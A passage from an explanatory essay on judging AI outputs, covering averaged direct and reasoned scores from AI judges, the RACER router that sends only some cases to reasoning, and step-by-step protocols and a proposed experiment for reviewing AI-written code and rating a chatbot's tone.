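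*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes a similar procedure for business decisions. People choose in advance which components to rate, then rate each one from the relevant facts without letting the others influence them. They first rate any component that could settle the decision by itself, and they discuss the overall decision only after finishing all the ratings. In an interview with The Washington Post carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that one essential purpose of the method was "basically to delay intuition".

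The evidence for the procedure comes mostly from research on job interviews. A venture capital firm that adopted it reported better decisions on several investments, but Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony say the procedure's effects will take years to measure.

In the poster experiment, people liked their choices less after thinking about separate good and bad points. But the women chose their own points to write about, and may have picked the ones that were easiest to express. The army's interviewers instead rated the same six traits for every recruit, and later performance showed whether the ratings were useful. Rating components should therefore help most when an organisation can choose them in advance and check them against results. Nobody seems to have tested whether it harms judgments of tone.

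An AI judge can rate each component in a separate conversation, so that an output's polished style doesn't raise its accuracy score. The judge then has to read the output once for each component.

### Averaging a direct score and a reasoned score

Chegini and colleagues tested a simple way to use both kinds of AI judgment. The model scores each item once without reasoning and once with it, and the final score is the average of the two. Suppose a safe item and an unsafe one get these probabilities of being unsafe:

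| | Direct score | Reasoned score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe item | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.645 |
| Unsafe item | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.845 |

The reasoned scores tie, so no cut-off can catch the unsafe item without also flagging the safe one. The averages differ, and any cut-off between 0.645 and 0.845 separates the two items. Averaging works here because the direct scores still contain information that the reasoned scores have lost. If the direct scores had been reversed, averaging would have ranked the safe item as more dangerous.

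When QwQ-32B could flag at most 1% of supported answers in the COVID-19 question set described earlier, it caught 79.2% of unsupported answers with averaged scores, compared with 70.6% with reasoning alone. Across all six sets of this kind, averaging did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better, on both accuracy and recall under the 1% limit.

Chegini and colleagues report these results only for checking answers against a source document. Safety classifiers, whose recall often fell most with reasoning, may not benefit as much. The researchers also gave the two scores equal weight, and a different weighting might suit other tasks better. Adding a direct verdict takes little extra compute for an organisation that already uses a reasoning judge. If reasoning takes six times as many tokens as a direct verdict, using both takes seven times as many.

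### Choosing which cases need reasoning

An organisation that can't afford to reason about every case could reserve reasoning for the cases where it is likely to help. Zhang and colleagues built a system called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing) to do this. A small neural network, the *router*, receives a numerical summary of the question and two candidate answers, and sends the case either to a direct judge or to the same model with reasoning turned on. In its basic form, the router learns to

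maximise E[r(z, a)] subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

where z is the case and a is the choice of judge. The reward r is 1 if that judge's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, c is the cost in tokens, C is the budget, and E means the average over cases. Costs are relative to a direct verdict, which costs 1.

Suppose a direct judgment uses 1 unit of compute, reasoning always uses 6, and the budget is an average of 2 per case. The router can then send 20 of every 100 cases to the reasoning judge, because 80 × 1 + 20 × 6 = 200. Say the direct judge gets 80 cases right, and reasoning would correct 12 of its errors but turn 4 of its correct verdicts into errors. Reasoning about every case would give 88 right answers. A router that picked 20 cases at random would get between 81 and 82 right on average, but one that sent all 12 correctable errors to the reasoning judge and none of the 4 harmful cases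 would get 92 right. Selective reasoning can therefore be more accurate than reasoning about every case, while using less compute.

A real router has to predict which cases these are before either judge gives a verdict. On new cases similar to its training data, RACER matched and often exceeded the accuracy of reasoning every time, at about half the cost. On benchmarks it hadn't trained on, it still beat a router that picked the same share of cases for reasoning at random. The table compares RACER with the most accurate of three other routers on three test sets, with a budget of 4.

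| Size of judge | RACER: accuracy | RACER: cost | Best other router: accuracy | Best other router: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 72.2% | 3.6 | 71.6% | 3.4 |
| 4 billion | 85.8% | 3.4 | 84.7% | 3.4 |
| 8 billion | 90.0% | 3.9 | 88.9% | 3.4 |

RACER beat the other routers by only about one point, and it spent more than they did with two of the three judges. Most of the benefit probably comes from choosing cases at all rather than from RACER's particular method.

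What sets RACER apart is that it prepares for cases unlike its training data. It solves a more cautious version of the problem:

maximise min E[r(z, a)] subject to max E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

The minimum and maximum cover every mix of cases within a set distance of the training data. In practice, training gives extra weight to cases where the router does badly and, to keep it within budget, to expensive cases. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained routers on data where reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as a direct verdict, then used them on data where it cost 4.7 times as much. A version that guarded only against high costs stayed within its budget but was less accurate. They acknowledge that an overly cautious router uses too little reasoning.

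RACER also counts all errors equally. A router that maximises accuracy might send cases to a judge that is right more often but too confident when it is wrong, so an organisation with a strict limit on false alarms would have to change the reward.

Sun and colleagues suggest a different signal for choosing cases, the gap between a score from a middle layer of the model and one from the final layer. When the gap was wide, the final score tended to be further from the human rating, so an organisation could send those conversations to a person or a reasoning judge. A wide gap indicates that the quick score is doubtful, but doesn't show whether reasoning would improve it.

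### A protocol for reviewing AI-written code

For code, the second score should usually count, because tests can confirm or refute the reasons. A reviewer of the payment function described earlier, which tries again when the bank doesn't answer, could proceed as follows:

1. Read the code before seeing the AI assistant's explanation, and record a quick verdict and a confidence level.
2. Check anything that could settle the matter, starting with the test of what happens if the bank's reply gets lost.
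3. Explain step by step how the function works, and note any step that is unclear.
4. Rate correctness, security and error handling separately, citing a line of code or a test result for each.
5. Imagine that the function has failed badly after release, and spend two minutes listing possible causes.
6. Read the assistant's explanation and check any claim that conflicts with the earlier notes.
7. Give a final verdict and confidence level, with the same paperwork for approval as for rejection.

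The fifth step adapts Klein's *premortem*, in which a team imagines its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people think of more criticisms when told that a failure is certain, and because it lets team members voice doubts they might otherwise suppress. The step also makes the reviewer look for reasons against approval, the kind of reasons that improved calibration in earlier experiments.

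The full procedure might take half an hour, so a team should keep it for code where a mistake would be serious. A function that formats receipts may need only the tests and a quick verdict. The team should also slip in functions with known faults and tell reviewers afterwards what they missed, because reviewers need that feedback to develop good intuitions. There is evidence for several of the individual steps, mostly from other tasks, but researchers have not tested the whole procedure.

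If an AI judge reviews the code, it can give a direct score and a reasoned score in separate conversations. The team can then use code with known faults to test whether the average of the two scores does better than either one alone.

### A protocol for rating tone

Suppose an airline wants to know whether its chatbot's replies sound sincere to customers who have cancelled a trip because of a death in the family. The rater's first score should count. The rater reads the customer's message and the reply, then immediately rates how sincere the reply sounds on a seven-point scale. The software locks the rating, and nobody asks for a reason.

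A different person, or an AI judge, checks whether the reply states the refund policy correctly. Separating the two jobs keeps a factual error from lowering the tone rating, and keeps a warm tone from making the error easier to miss. Several raters should score each reply, because one person's preferences can change within days and averaging their scores reduces the effect.

The airline may still want examples for training the chatbot. In a random tenth of cases, the software could lock the rating and then ask the rater to mark the phrase that stood out most. Raters would soon learn that the question sometimes follows, so the airline should check whether their ratings change when it introduces the question. It should also compare the ratings with customers' reactions, such as answers to a short survey, and show raters the results. If the ratings don't predict the reactions, the airline has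 less reason to protect the raters' impressions this carefully.

The drawback of this protocol is that the airline can't explain an individual rating. It can only test what influences its raters in general, for example by varying the length of a reply. Unexplained ratings would be a poor basis for a decision that seriously affects someone, such as rejecting an insurance claim, because that person may have a right to an explanation.

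### An experiment to compare the orders

Researchers could compare the four orders by having people and AI judges assess the same outputs in each order. Half the outputs could be functions, some with planted faults. The other half could be replies to customers who had said whether the reply comforted them, so judgments of tone could be checked without relying on experts.

Each human reviewer would have to use only one order, because reviewers would remember outputs they had already judged. The researchers would assign reviewers at random and include a fifth group that gave only verdicts but spent as long on each output as the group that wrote reasons first. Otherwise, any benefit of writing might come from the extra time. AI judges could use every order on every output, in a new conversation each time. All groups should give the same kind of verdict, since *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing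 LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that AI judges often score one answer higher but choose the other in a direct comparison.

The researchers would measure recall, false positives, discrimination, threshold, calibration and time. To detect a rise in recall from 70% to 80% with the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection), each group would need about this many judgments of bad outputs:

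n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

The real number would be higher, because one reviewer's judgments are not independent of each other. Measuring recall at a 1% false-positive rate would take thousands of acceptable outputs, which is practical only for AI judges.

The experiment could also measure the quality of the reasons. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a yes-or-no test of whether a judge's rationale identifies a specific, substantive difference between two answers. General praise such as "more accurate" and remarks about formatting both fail. The test covers only correct verdicts, so the experiment would need another way to assess the reasons given for wrong ones.

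If the explanations for the earlier results are right, writing reasons first should improve discrimination on code and reduce it on tone, especially among experienced raters who have never learned words for what they notice. In the group that gives two scores, the second score should be better for code and the first for tone. If giving the verdict first is as accurate as giving no reasons at all, organisations could collect reasons that way without harming the verdict. If writing reasons first does not harm judgments of tone, there would be little need for a separate tone protocol.
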